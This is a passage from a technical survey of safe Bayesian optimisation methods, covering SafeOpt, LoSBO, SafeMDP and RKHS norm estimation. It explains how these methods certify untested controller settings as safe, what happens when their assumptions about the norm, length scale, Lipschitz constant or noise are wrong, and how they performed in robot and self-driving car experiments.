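This works because, in an RKHS, f(x) is the inner product of f with the function k(x, ·). The difference f(x) − f(x′) is therefore the inner product of f with k(x, ·) − k(x′, ·), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most the product of their norms. The second norm is d_k(x, x′).

The user no longer has to supply L but still needs a bound B on the RKHS norm, which the confidence intervals already require. For the squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1, d_k is at most the ordinary distance divided by the length scale ℓ. The rule therefore certifies every point that the Lipschitz rule would certify with L = B/ℓ, the constant implied by the norm bound.

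Using kernel distance instead of the Lipschitz rule extends the reach only slightly. Under a norm bound B, f can't exceed B. With a threshold of zero, even a setting with value B can certify only settings within kernel distance 1, where the correlation is at least one half. For the squared exponential kernel, this limit is 1.18 length scales, compared with 1 under the Lipschitz rule. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, it is 0.97 length scales.

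Whether the rule can cross a gap again depends on the kernel. If correlation always falls with distance, every point between x′ and x is also closer to x′ in kernel distance than x is, so the earlier path argument applies. That argument does not hold for the periodic kernel, because settings 1 and 9 are at kernel distance zero and a good value at one certifies the other.

The kernel-distance rule uses less information than the GP's own lower bound, because each certificate relies on only one tested setting. Suppose the length scale is 2, and we know the exact values at −1 and 1 and want to certify 0. The rule subtracts 0.48B from the better of the two values. The GP combines both values and subtracts only 0.17B from its prediction.

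In return, the convergence theorem applies to the rule the search actually runs. The paper presents this as an advantage over the practical version of SafeOpt-MC, which avoids the Lipschitz constant but loses its exploration guarantee. The argument depends on the norm being right. All the paper's experiments use a norm of 1. The synthetic tests scaled their functions to have that norm, but the test on a simulated Franka robot arm assumed it. The search on the arm ran for 200 trials without a violation, using noise bounds obtained from simulated samples.

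### Learning the constraint inside the seed

SGP-UCB, the algorithm by Amani and colleagues described earlier, avoids stepwise expansion. It first samples at random within the seed for T′ rounds. These samples must provide enough information about the safety function g for the GP to certify the best safe setting, wherever that lies. GP-UCB then chooses among the certified settings.

This is possible if g has only finitely many unknown coefficients. Such a function can be written as

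g(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_mφ_m(x),

with known features φⱼ and unknown weights θⱼ. A straight line has the features 1 and x, and a quadratic adds x². Each reading gives one equation for the weights. If the seed contains m settings with linearly independent features, repeated readings there determine all the weights, and the weights determine g everywhere. A gap between the seed and the optimum then makes no difference, as in the earlier quadratic example.

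The number of readings this takes depends on how spread out the seed is. Suppose g is a straight line and the experimenter wants its value at 10. From a seed of {0, 1}, the value is 10g(1) − 9g(0). With n readings at each setting and noise variance σ², the error variance of the estimate is 181σ²/n. From {0, 5}, the value is 2g(5) − g(0), and the error variance is 5σ²/n. The narrow seed therefore needs about 36 times as many readings for the same accuracy.

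Amani and colleagues summarise the quality of the seed by λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the seed. It is zero when the seed cannot determine all the weights. With βₜ again standing for the squared multiplier, a first phase of

T′ = max(8σ²β_T / (λε²), (8/λ) ln(m/δ))

rounds is enough to certify the benchmark setting, which is the best one with g(x) ≥ h + ε. The total regret over T rounds is then at most

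C·T′ + √(C₁Tβ_Tγ_T),

where C bounds how much f can vary between settings. The first term is the cost of the random sampling, and the second is the usual bound for GP-UCB. Since T′ grows only logarithmically with T, the average regret per round tends to zero for suitable kernels. This regret is relative to the best setting with a safety margin of ε anywhere in D, which is a stronger promise than SafeOpt makes. However, the guarantee is Bayesian, because Amani and colleagues assume that f and g are random draws from known GPs.

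Kernels such as the squared exponential have infinitely many features, so the proof uses a finite approximation, and the resulting first phase is far too long to use. In the simulations by Amani and colleagues, with 100 settings, 500 rounds, noise standard deviation 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula for such kernels would require more than 73,000 rounds of random sampling even if λ were as large as 1. They instead ended the first phase once the certified set had stopped growing for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most, so the simulations test a heuristic. A version without the first phase had almost linear regret, which shows that the phase matters.

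### When the system has to find its way back

So far, the experimenter could pick any certified setting for each trial, whatever the previous one was. But a rover exploring a crater has to drive to each new place, and it may arrive somewhere safe that it can't leave. SafeMDP, which Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause introduced in 2016, extends the reachability operator to this case. It treats the system as a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that lead from one to another. The effect of each action is known, but the safety of each state isn't.

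A state joins the set S only if it meets three conditions:

- Some state s′ in S certifies it through the Lipschitz test.
- A single action leads to it from a state in S.
- From it, a route leads back to S that passes only through states that already meet the Lipschitz test.

In this example, four states A, B, C and D lie in a row, with neighbours at distance 1, L = 1, ε = 0 and a safety threshold of 0. Their safety values are 1.5, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. The rover starts at A and can drive both ways between A and B. It can slide down from B to C, but from C it can only move to D.

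State C is safe, and B's value of 1.2 is high enough to certify it, so the Lipschitz operator gives {A, B, C}. SafeMDP stops at {A, B} because a rover at C would have to enter the unsafe state D or stay at C permanently.

Suppose instead that the same four states are at the corners of a square, D has the value 0.6, and a track runs from D to A. State A is now next to D, and its value of 1.5 certifies D before the rover has visited it. The route from C through D to A then meets the third condition, so SafeMDP admits C and then D. If the states stay in a row and only the track is added, C remains out of reach even though the whole loop is safe. The rover can't enter C until D is certified, but A and B are too far from D to certify it, and the rover can reach D only through C.

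The guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's. With high probability the rover never enters an unsafe state, and it eventually covers every state reachable under the stricter operator. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods of this kind have strong guarantees for finite sets of states but scale poorly to continuous problems.

One method certifies whole policies, which are rules for choosing an action in every state. It draws many versions of the system's unknown dynamics from a Gaussian process (GP) and accepts a policy only if its expected total cost over an episode stays below a tightened limit in all of them. Instead of requiring a known safe starting point, the method assumes that at least one policy is safe under every version of the dynamics that the prior allows. Each episode starts afresh, so the policy doesn't need a way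 back to a safe state. However, limiting the expected total cost is a weaker guarantee than requiring every visited state to be safe.

The proof needs enough draws for at least one to be close to the true dynamics. With a norm bound of 3 and a failure probability of 1%, that takes at least 412 draws for a one-dimensional state and about 300 million for a four-dimensional one. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

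### What "converges to the reachable optimum" means

Two methods can each converge to the best setting they can reach and still end at different values. On the eleven-setting grid with seed {1}, recommending setting 2 gives zero regret against the Lipschitz search's benchmark but falls 0.6 short of SGP-UCB's.

The symbol ε also has different meanings. In SafeOpt it is the full width of an interval, in ISE-BO it is half the width, and in SGP-UCB it is the safety margin that the benchmark setting must have. Equal values of ε in two theorems therefore don't imply equal accuracy.

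Experiments can also use a different certification rule from the theorem. Amani and colleagues point out that earlier papers proved convergence for the Lipschitz operator but used only the GP to certify settings in their experiments. Those experiments are evidence about safety and performance under the GP rule, but they don't show how much of R̄_ε(S₀) the search covered.

| Rule | What certifies a new setting | What the search is measured against | Guarantee beyond safety |
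|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | One certified setting and L | Best value in R̄_ε(S₀) | Reaches it to within ε |
| GP lower bound alone | All readings through the kernel | No set defined | None proved |
| SafeOpt-MC with L | L, for every constraint | Best value in the set that passes all constraints | Reaches it to within ε |
| ISE-BO | All readings through the kernel | Best value in the set that every well-behaved GP certifies | Covers the set, on finite domains |
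| Kernel distance | One certified setting and the RKHS norm | Best value in the kernel-distance set | Reaches it to within ε, if the multiplier grows slowly enough |
| SGP-UCB | All readings, after sampling a rich seed | Best setting anywhere with safety margin ε | Average regret tends to zero for suitable kernels |
| SafeMDP | L, an action leading there and a safe way back | The set of states that meet all three conditions | Covers the set to within ε |

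## What happens when the assumptions behind a certificate are wrong

Every certification rule described so far depends on numbers the user must supply, such as the confidence multiplier, the norm bound, the kernel's length scale or the Lipschitz constant. If one of them is wrong, the algorithm still issues certificates that look the same as valid ones. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt on artificial functions for which they knew the right numbers, to measure how often such certificates fail.

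### Fixed multipliers and the violations they cause

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has replaced the proven multiplier with a heuristic, usually a constant. The first quadrotor experiment and SafeMDP used 2, and later robot-learning methods used 3 or 4. By default, the Python library SafeOpt uses a multiplier of 2 and certifies settings from the GP alone. It also accepts a function that computes the multiplier in each round, so a user could supply a proven one, but only if they have a norm bound to compute it from.

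A constant multiplier voids the guarantee. Even without noise, the multiplier must be at least the norm bound B, so a multiplier of 2 covers only functions with a norm of 2 or less.

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals on their own. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 on the range from 0 to 1, using a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a GP with the correct kernel and noise level, and checked whether the band μ ± 2σ contained the whole function. The band failed on an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. If every function had had the same failure rate, the standard deviation would have been only about 45. The band must therefore have failed very often on some functions and hardly ever on others, so a good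 record on one system is weak evidence that it will hold on another.

A band that misses the function somewhere doesn't always lead to an unsafe experiment, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average value, which made part of the range unsafe, and gave the algorithm a valid Lipschitz constant, 10% above the steepest true slope. One version used a multiplier of 2. The others used the Abbasi-Yadkori bound with δ = 0.01 and different values for the norm, a combination they call Real-β-SafeOpt. They ran each version 10,000 times on each of the 100 functions.

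| Version | Never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |

Final performance is the height of the recommended setting above the threshold, as a share of the maximum's height above it.

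The violations happened even though the Lipschitz constant was valid. SafeOpt extends its certificates from the lower ends of its confidence intervals, including those at settings it has certified but not yet tested. If one of these lower ends is above the true value, the next extension starts too high and can certify an unsafe setting. A valid Lipschitz constant limits how far this error spreads but does not prevent it.

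At δ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that at most 1% of runs have violations, for every function with a norm within the bound. In the row for a norm of 2.5, the average violation rate is 0.859%, but the rate on the worst function is more than thirteen times the guaranteed 1%. The average can therefore mislead someone tuning a machine, who has only one function and cannot tell beforehand whether it is one with a high violation rate.

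Fiedler and colleagues picked the worst function after seeing the results. This is fair because a single counterexample disproves a guarantee about all functions, and with 10,000 runs the chance error in that function's rate is only about one percentage point. The average rates are harder to apply to real systems because they depend on how the team generated the functions and where it set the threshold. Nobody knows how closely a drone or a patient resembles a random function of norm 10.

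### Why a valid multiplier can stop the search

With the correct norm, SafeOpt broke the safety limit in none of a million runs, but almost a third of the runs never moved beyond the starting point. Both results come from the multiplier that sets the width of the confidence interval. A wide interval rarely misses the true value, but its lower end is also less likely to be high enough to certify a neighbouring point as safe.

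The table shows the size of the effect for a single seed, with prior variance 1, noise variance 0.01 and δ = 0.01. It gives how far the lower end of the GP's interval at the seed is below the GP's estimate there, after one reading and after 20.

| Multiplier | After 1 reading | After 20 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Proven, norm 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Proven, norm 10 | 1.37 | 0.32 |
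| Proven, norm 20 | 2.36 | 0.54 |

To certify its nearest neighbour, the seed has to be above the threshold by roughly this distance plus L times the grid spacing. If the grid is fine enough, a seed that is 0.5 above the threshold can certify its neighbour after one reading with a multiplier of 2. With the proven multiplier for norm 10 it needs about eight readings, and for norm 20, 20 readings are not enough. A user whose search won't start can therefore measure the seed again, reduce the noise or look for a seed further above the threshold without weakening the guarantee.

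Lowering the norm bound would be easier, and the test results make it tempting. When the bound is reduced from 20 to 2.5, 97% of runs start instead of 32%, and final performance rises by 12 percentage points. The user sees these benefits immediately, but most runs give no sign that the bound is now too low.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that this kind of adjustment isn't allowed in the problem as posed, because the limit applies from the first experiment and there is no trial period in which to find a multiplier that works. An experimenter who finds one by trial and error on the system has already risked the violations that the method was meant to prevent. One who reuses a value such as 2 from earlier work has a cautious search without a guarantee. They think this describes most successful applications, so they regard heuristic SafeOpt and Real-β-SafeOpt as solving different problems and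 don't use the performance of the first as a benchmark for the second.

The lack of violations at norm 10 also suggests that valid intervals are wider than they need to be, at least on these functions. With no violation in 10,000 runs on a given function, the true violation rate there is very probably below 0.03%, far less than the 1% allowed. Tighter bounds could remove some of this excess width. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) derives a new one for normally distributed noise, but users still need a valid norm to apply it.

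### Why nobody can state the norm of a real system

Mathematicians understand the RKHS norm well and can write it in several equivalent ways. Fiedler and colleagues went through these and found none that turns engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some express the norm through the function's values at finitely many settings. These need exact values, which an experimenter doesn't have, and computing them on any finite list of settings gives only a lower bound. Others express it through the function's frequencies. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between settings,

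‖f‖ₖ² is proportional to ∫ |f̂(ω)|² / k̂(ω) dω,

where f̂ and k̂ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. The norm is therefore a kind of energy in which high frequencies count more.

With the squared exponential kernel, high frequencies add enormously more to the norm than low ones, because the weight 1/k̂(ω) grows like exp(ℓ²ω²/2). For example, a bell-shaped hump of height 1 might have a width parameter of five length scales and carry a ripple under the same envelope, with a wavelength of one length scale and a height of 0.001. Nobody would notice the ripple on a plot, and it raises the steepest slope by about 5% at most. Yet the norm of the ripple alone is about 17 times that of the hump. To bound the norm, an engineer would have to rule out such ripples, although they are far too small to affect safety.

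A flat function shows the same mismatch. On a continuous range, any nonzero constant has infinite norm under this kernel. A function in the RKHS can be continued beyond the range in only one way, and that continuation must approach zero at large distances, which a constant doesn't do. No finite B therefore covers a system whose performance never changes, even though such a system is as easy to predict as possible. Subtracting the constant first solves the problem if the user knows the constant.

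Users can't solve this by choosing a very cautious bound on the norm, because without a sense of scale they can't tell whether 20 is cautious or reckless. In the tests, setting the bound to twice the true norm stopped two thirds of the runs, and setting it to a quarter of the true norm caused violations. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms as long as that safety depends on such a bound.

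A run with a wrong norm may still be unlikely to cause harm. The bound is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and most runs in the 2.5 row of the table stay safe without it. However, the user can no longer say how likely a violation is.

### A length scale that is too long

The norm is defined relative to a kernel, so a correct norm doesn't help if the kernel is wrong. The most important kernel parameter is usually the length scale. In the earlier one-reading example, a reading of 2 at setting 0 certified every setting up to 0.60 when the length scale was 1. If the user enters a length scale of 4 instead, the same reading certifies every setting up to 2.4. Under that model, the chance that the value at 2.4 is below the threshold is 2.3%. If the true length scale is 1, the chance is 46%, because the reading provides almost no information about a setting so far away.

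Fiedler and colleagues generated functions from a Matérn kernel, then gave the GP a Matérn kernel with four times the length scale. Real-β-SafeOpt broke the limit in some runs because the norm it had been given was correct only for the original kernel. With ν = 3/2 and one parameter, stretching the length scale fourfold can increase a function's norm up to eightfold, so a function of norm 10 may need a bound of 80.

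Both Real-β-SafeOpt and the team's own alternative performed worse with a length scale a fifth of the true one than with one that was too long, because a shorter length scale means each reading gives less information about nearby settings. Using the wrong kernel family mattered much less. Performance hardly changed when the functions came from a Matérn kernel and the model used a squared exponential kernel with the same length scale, even though such functions generally lie outside the model's RKHS. Fiedler and colleagues suspect this was because the length scale was right.

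In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the software often refits the length scale as readings come in. In a safe search, each refit also changes which settings count as safe. All the readings come from the certified region, so if the function is smooth there and steep beyond it, the fitted length scale will tend to be too long at the boundary, where it matters most.

According to a September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues, many papers on safe tuning report fixed GP settings, most commonly a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and short length scales. This is a sensible precaution, but the review notes that it is often unclear how to find these values for a truly unknown system. It cites a 2019 experiment on an autonomous racing car in which wrong GP settings led to safety violations. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) cites two further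 applications in which refitting the settings during the search also led to safety violations.

### LoSBO: certificates that don't depend on the model

Fiedler and colleagues propose taking the GP out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), needs a safe seed, a valid Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the noise never exceeds in either direction. After a reading yₜ₋₁ at setting xₜ₋₁, the certified set becomes

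Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ {x in D : yₜ₋₁ − E − L·d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h}.

The proof is a short induction. All settings in S₀ are safe by assumption. Suppose that all settings in Sₜ₋₁ are safe, and that the rule now adds x. The noise is at most E, so the true value at the tested setting is at least yₜ₋₁ − E. Between there and x, the function can fall by at most L·d(xₜ₋₁, x). Therefore

f(x) ≥ f(xₜ₋₁) − L·d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ yₜ₋₁ − E − L·d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h,

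and every setting in Sₜ is safe. LoSBO tests only members of Sₜ, so it never tests an unsafe one.

The proof uses no kernel, norm or multiplier, and the result is certain, not just highly probable. LoSBO still uses a GP to find expanders and potential maximisers and to choose among them, exactly as SafeOpt does, but a poor model can now only waste experiments. The certificates stay valid even if the user sets the multiplier to 2, changes it halfway through or refits the length scale after every reading.

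The same argument covers noise bounds that vary between settings or differ for upward and downward errors. It also works if the function can fall by at most some other known amount φ(d) over a distance d, instead of L·d.

On the eleven-setting grid with L = 1 and h = 0, suppose that the noise never exceeds 0.5. A first reading of 2.0 at setting 1 certifies settings 0 and 2, since 2.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. A reading of 2.6 at setting 2 then certifies everything up to setting 4. Certifying setting 5 requires a reading of at least 1.5 at setting 4, where the true value is only 1.2. LoSBO doesn't average readings, so it can't certify setting 5 until a single reading is at least 0.3 too high. If the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, about one reading in five is high enough. If large errors are rare, the wait can be very long.

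Users may also want to choose E larger than the noise requires. If E equals the largest possible error, b, a certified setting can have a true value just above the threshold, h, and still give a reading below it. This looks like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. With E = 2b, every newly certified setting has a true value of at least h + b, so its readings can't fall below h. However, the larger E also limits how far the search can reach. In the example, E = 1 would require a reading of 2.0 at setting 4 to certify setting 5, but the highest possible reading there is 1.7, so the search could never certify setting 5.

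### What the LoSBO tests show

In the comparison with the other versions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and had the highest final performance, at 90.90%. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function's slope and added 10%, so the proof already ruled out violations, provided the noise bound was correct. The tests therefore measure how well the search performs when its safety inputs are right.

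In separate tests with 20 experiments per run, LoSBO did better than Real-β-SafeOpt, even when Real-β-SafeOpt had the correct kernel, norm, noise level and Lipschitz constant. Fiedler and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier of 2, which is too optimistic for functions of norm 10 and makes the search less conservative. In LoSBO, this optimism affects only the choice among certified settings.

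The test conditions suited LoSBO, however. The noise was at most 0.01, so a single reading was almost exact and averaging would have helped little. With noisier readings, a GP can combine many of them, while each LoSBO certificate still comes from one. All the functions had one parameter, and the seed lay in the same safe interval as the global maximum, so no unsafe gap separated them. The paper also presents LoS-GP-UCB, a variant without a grid, for problems with more parameters.

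There is no proof that LoSBO covers a reachable set. SafeOpt's proof doesn't carry over because LoSBO's certificates need a sufficiently high reading, and a narrow interval at an expander has no effect on them. Once the uncertainty at a setting is small, the selection rule may stop choosing that setting before such a reading arrives. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that this happens on some functions, but they didn't encounter one.

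A search that eventually tests every certified setting has a simple guarantee, although expanders were meant to avoid testing them all. If the noise never exceeds b, each reading is at least f(x) − b, so one test at x certifies everything that the Lipschitz operator would certify with an error of E + b. The search therefore covers R̄_ε(S₀) with ε = E + b.

### Lipschitz certificates on a real car

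Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. Each trial was one lap of a closed track, at about 55 km/h on the straights. The car had to stay within 2 m of its planned path. On the longest straight, the software simulated a sudden 1 m sideways error, such as a gust of wind might cause, and the car's rate of turn afterwards had to stay below 0.2 radians per second. The algorithm could try a setting only once readings had certified it for both constraints.

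Stopping after every lap was impractical, so the algorithm chose the next setting while the car was driving with the current one. It added the current setting to the GP as a provisional data point, to avoid choosing something too similar, but used only finished laps for certificates. Adding a provisional point would be risky in a method that certifies from the GP's uncertainty, because it would narrow the intervals before the lap had been measured.

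The search first tuned one parameter and improved the score by 70% in 15 laps. It then tuned all three parameters, starting from a good setting found in the first stage, and gained another 28% in 13 laps. No lap broke either limit.

The Lipschitz constants came from simulations and expert knowledge. For the turn rate, the team used 3 in simulation and 1.5 on the car, with each parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1. Halving the constant doubled the permitted step. Even a lap with no turning after the disturbance would have a margin of only 0.2, which allows a step of 0.13 of the parameter range with a constant of 1.5 and 0.07 with a constant of 3, before any allowance for noise. The lower value caused no violation in the 28 laps, but that doesn't prove it was a valid bound.

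The experiment also violated the noise assumption. Faults in the communication link sent some false readings to the optimiser, and the team found the correct values in the logs only afterwards. Menn and colleagues describe the method as robust to these errors, but the proof does not cover readings whose error exceeds the permitted bound. If the error exceeds the bound by e, LoSBO can certify settings up to e/L too far away, and it never withdraws a certificate.

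In simulation, the team compared the method with SafeOpt-MC using heuristic intervals, running each 100 times with one, two and three parameters. Neither method broke a limit, and they performed about equally well when both waited for each lap's result, so the heuristic did no visible harm on this controller. The advantage of the Lipschitz version is what a user can check beforehand.

### Is L easier to know than the norm?

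In one respect, LoSBO clearly assumes less than the original SafeOpt theorem, which needs both a norm bound and a Lipschitz bound L. LoSBO needs only L of these two. With the squared exponential kernel, a valid L follows from a valid norm bound, but not the other way round.

L also has a meaning that engineers recognise. Fiedler and colleagues point to sensitivity analysis as a way to estimate it, and their 2025 follow-up adds physical knowledge and detailed simulations as sources. But Stenger and colleagues write that finding an upper bound on L is "not trivial" in practice.

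When a controller is being tuned, the slope of a performance measure can grow without limit as the system nears instability. Suppose a system follows xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the user tunes a. The long-run variance of x is 1/(1 − a²), which the user wants to keep small. The slope of this curve is 1.8 at a = 0.5, about 50 at a = 0.9 and about 5,000 at a = 0.99. The system becomes unstable at a = 1, and no finite Lipschitz constant L bounds the slope all the way up to that point.

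On a continuous range, the bound L has to hold only inside the true safe set. Suppose the rule certifies x from x′, so that f(x′) − L·d(x′, x) is at least h. If f fell below h somewhere on the straight line from x′ to x, it would first reach h at some earlier point z. The line is safe up to z, so L is valid there, and f(z) is at least f(x′) − L·d(x′, z). This is more than f(x′) − L·d(x′, x), and therefore more than h, so f can't have reached h at z. The argument works only if f is continuous and the range contains the whole line.

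The user can therefore ignore how steep the function becomes once the limit is broken. A constant of 5.7 is enough if the variance must not exceed 2, but a limit of 5 requires about 45. The larger constant still slows the search. At a = 0 the variance is 1, which leaves a margin of 4, but one exact reading there certifies settings only up to a = 0.09, because the rule allows for the steepest slope everywhere.

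If no simulation is available, L can be estimated from the steepest slope between any two readings. With exact readings, that slope can never exceed the true L, so the estimate is usually too low, and underestimating L is more dangerous than overestimating it. The readings also have to come from settings already known to be safe, and the function may be steepest outside them.

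## Certificates estimated from data

An RKHS norm calculated from exact readings is usually too low, as is a Lipschitz constant estimated from measured slopes. The GP's noise-free prediction s has the smallest norm of all functions that pass through the readings, so ‖f‖ₖ is at least ‖s‖ₖ.

The readings provide no upper bound. Suppose the true value at an untested setting x is lower than the prediction by c. The smallest norm that allows this is

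√(‖s‖ₖ² + c²/σ(x)²),

where σ(x) is the posterior standard deviation for noise-free data. If ‖s‖ₖ = 1 and σ(x) = 0.5, a dip of 3 requires a norm of 6.1 and a dip of 30 requires a norm of 60. Both functions fit every reading exactly, so no finite sample can rule out a sharp spike at a setting nobody has tested. Any method that estimates the norm has to assume that the unseen part of the function resembles the seen part in some way.

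### Estimating the norm from random functions

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) re-estimates the norm in every round of a SafeOpt search. Before the search, a small neural network is trained on simulated SafeOpt runs that use random functions with known norms. The network then predicts the norm from the norm of the GP's mean and a measure of how densely the search has sampled the range, both recorded after each experiment.

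A second step checks the prediction. The algorithm draws q random functions that pass through the readings, allowing for noise, and computes their norms. It accepts the predicted bound B if

B ≥ average norm + (largest − smallest possible norm) · √(ln(2/δ) / 2q).

If B fails the check, the algorithm draws more functions, up to a limit, and then multiplies B by a safety factor the user has chosen. In an example with a true norm of 1 and 5,000 random functions, the smallest acceptable bound was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

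The theorem states that an accepted B is at least the true norm with probability 1 − δ, provided that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as f. The probability concerns only the computer's draws. Drawing a million functions instead of 5,000 makes the average more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the real system's norm is below it.

The average depends heavily on ᾱ, a number the user picks. Each random function is a weighted sum of 100 copies of the kernel, with weights drawn uniformly from −ᾱ to ᾱ. For a kernel with unit variance, the squared norm of these functions averages 100ᾱ²/3 before they are fitted to data, so a typical norm is 5.8 for ᾱ = 1 and 0.23 for ᾱ = 0.04. Choosing ᾱ is therefore much like choosing a norm bound, although the data can later correct a poor choice. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the true norm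 is very large, the readings are few and ᾱ is too small.

The paper tests both cases on a function of norm 2. With ᾱ = 1, PACSBO explored faster than a SafeOpt search that assumed a norm of 10. With ᾱ = 0.04, it stayed safe, while SafeOpt with an assumed norm of 0.4 tested unsafe settings. In the second case, the random functions varied too little for the check to be very informative, so PACSBO relied mostly on the neural network's prediction. PACSBO also tuned two gains of a real rotary pendulum in 15 trials without a failure. The paper reports no violation rates over repeated runs.

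Part of the faster exploration came from estimating separate norms for three regions: the smallest convex region containing all tested settings, that region enlarged by 10%, and the whole range. A function may vary sharply only where the system is unstable, and a local norm leaves out that part. But the region used to certify a new setting has to include that setting, so a spike there still matters.

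The theorem covers a single estimate, but the search makes a new one every round. At the 90% confidence level used in the experiments, the permitted failure probabilities add up to more than 1 over 15 rounds, so the sum gives no guarantee. The 2024 paper leaves a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, provide such a proof for a successor that also estimates the norm from data, and they applied this method to physics simulators and a real inverted pendulum. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* points out that the statistical guarantees of both methods average over possible functions. Even when their assumptions hold, these guarantees are therefore weaker than SafeOpt's original one, which covers each fixed function within the norm bound.

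### Extrapolating the norm from finer and finer grids

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, write that no earlier estimator was reliable and had a solid theoretical foundation, although Tokmak had co-written the two methods above. Their own approach measures f without noise on a series of ever finer grids and computes the norm of the interpolating function on each. These norms rise towards the true one. If f is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, the remaining gap shrinks like a power of the grid spacing h:

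‖f‖ₖ² − ‖s_h‖ₖ² ≈ c·hᵇ.

Fitting c, b and the limit to the computed norms gives an estimate of ‖f‖ₖ. For example, if the squared norm is 3, 3.5 and 3.75 on grids with spacing 1, ½ and ¼, the gap to the limit halves each time, so the limit is 4 and the estimated norm is 2. A second algorithm sums upper estimates of all the remaining increases, which gives a slightly higher number intended as an upper bound.

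With up to 513 grid points and one Matérn kernel, the two algorithms estimated the norm of sin(2πx) on [−1, 1] as 21.190 and 21.288, while the true norm is 21.192. Across the test functions whose true norm the team could calculate, the second algorithm underestimated it only once, giving 4.49873 instead of 4.49880 for the same sine function with a rougher Matérn kernel. If f lies outside the RKHS, the estimated norms keep growing as the grid gets finer, which is a sign that the kernel is unsuitable.

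The team also estimated the norm of a computed control law for a simulated chemical reactor, obtaining 45.96. They used this estimate to bound the error of an interpolation from 50 points, and the bound held at every point on a 100 by 100 grid.

The extra smoothness assumption determines how the gap eventually shrinks, but not how fine the grid must be before it does. The algorithms can still miss a spike that fits between grid points, and the paper describes them as "to some extent heuristic" for finite data. They also need data from a dense grid over the whole range, which a safe search can't collect because the grid includes unsafe settings. The method therefore suits functions that a computer can evaluate freely, such as a simulator. Using the result on a real machine requires assuming that the machine's norm is no larger than the simulator's.

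### Drawing samples of the noise or of the function

The bound on the noise is another number that users often have to guess. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* still assumes a known RKHS norm but derives the noise bound from samples. In each round, the computer draws m values from the noise distribution and takes the largest magnitude as the bound. With one unknown function, the chance that a new reading's noise exceeds this bound is at most ν, with confidence 1 − κₜ, if

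(1 − ν)ᵐ ≤ κₜ.

The statement holds in every round with confidence 1 − κ if round t is allowed a failure probability of κₜ = 6κ/(π²t²), the same as in the union bound for GP-UCB. With the paper's values ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, this takes 71 samples in round 1 and 171 in round 200. The distribution can have heavy tails or depend on the setting, but the user must be able to sample from it.

The paper's safety theorem states that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ν, but the noise bound justifies this probability only for a single round. If each bound failed with probability 0.1, at least one of 200 would almost certainly fail. The bounds are more reliable than that, since a new value exceeds the largest of 71 samples only once in 72 cases. One noise value above its bound also rarely matters, because the multiplier depends on the sum of all the squared bounds. To get the full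 guarantee for 200 rounds, a user can set ν to 0.1/200, which raises the number of samples in the last round to about 36,000.

With small uniform noise, the method performed about as well as the standard one. With heavy-tailed noise that grew across the range, it stayed safe, while the standard method violated the safety constraint. However, the standard method ran with a noise level of 0.00001, when the actual standard deviation was about 0.11 halfway along the range from 0 to 1. Its violations therefore show the danger of a badly wrong noise level, and not necessarily of heavy tails.

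*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* also removes the norm bound by sampling whole functions. The user chooses a set of basis functions and a distribution for their coefficients. For each sample, the computer draws coefficients and noise values, then changes the coefficients as little as possible so that the function matches the readings. At every setting, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest value among the sampled functions, and its lower end certifies the setting in the usual way.

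The number of samples comes from the same kind of argument. With 1,000 settings there are 2,000 interval ends to determine, and the standard bound requires 21,338 functions for ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001. But most sampled functions never touch the edge of the band. A refined bound counts only those that do, and in the paper's example it required 674 functions, of which 28 determined the band. Reaching that number took several attempts and 1,877 functions in all. The basis functions can include jumps, which ordinary kernels do not allow.

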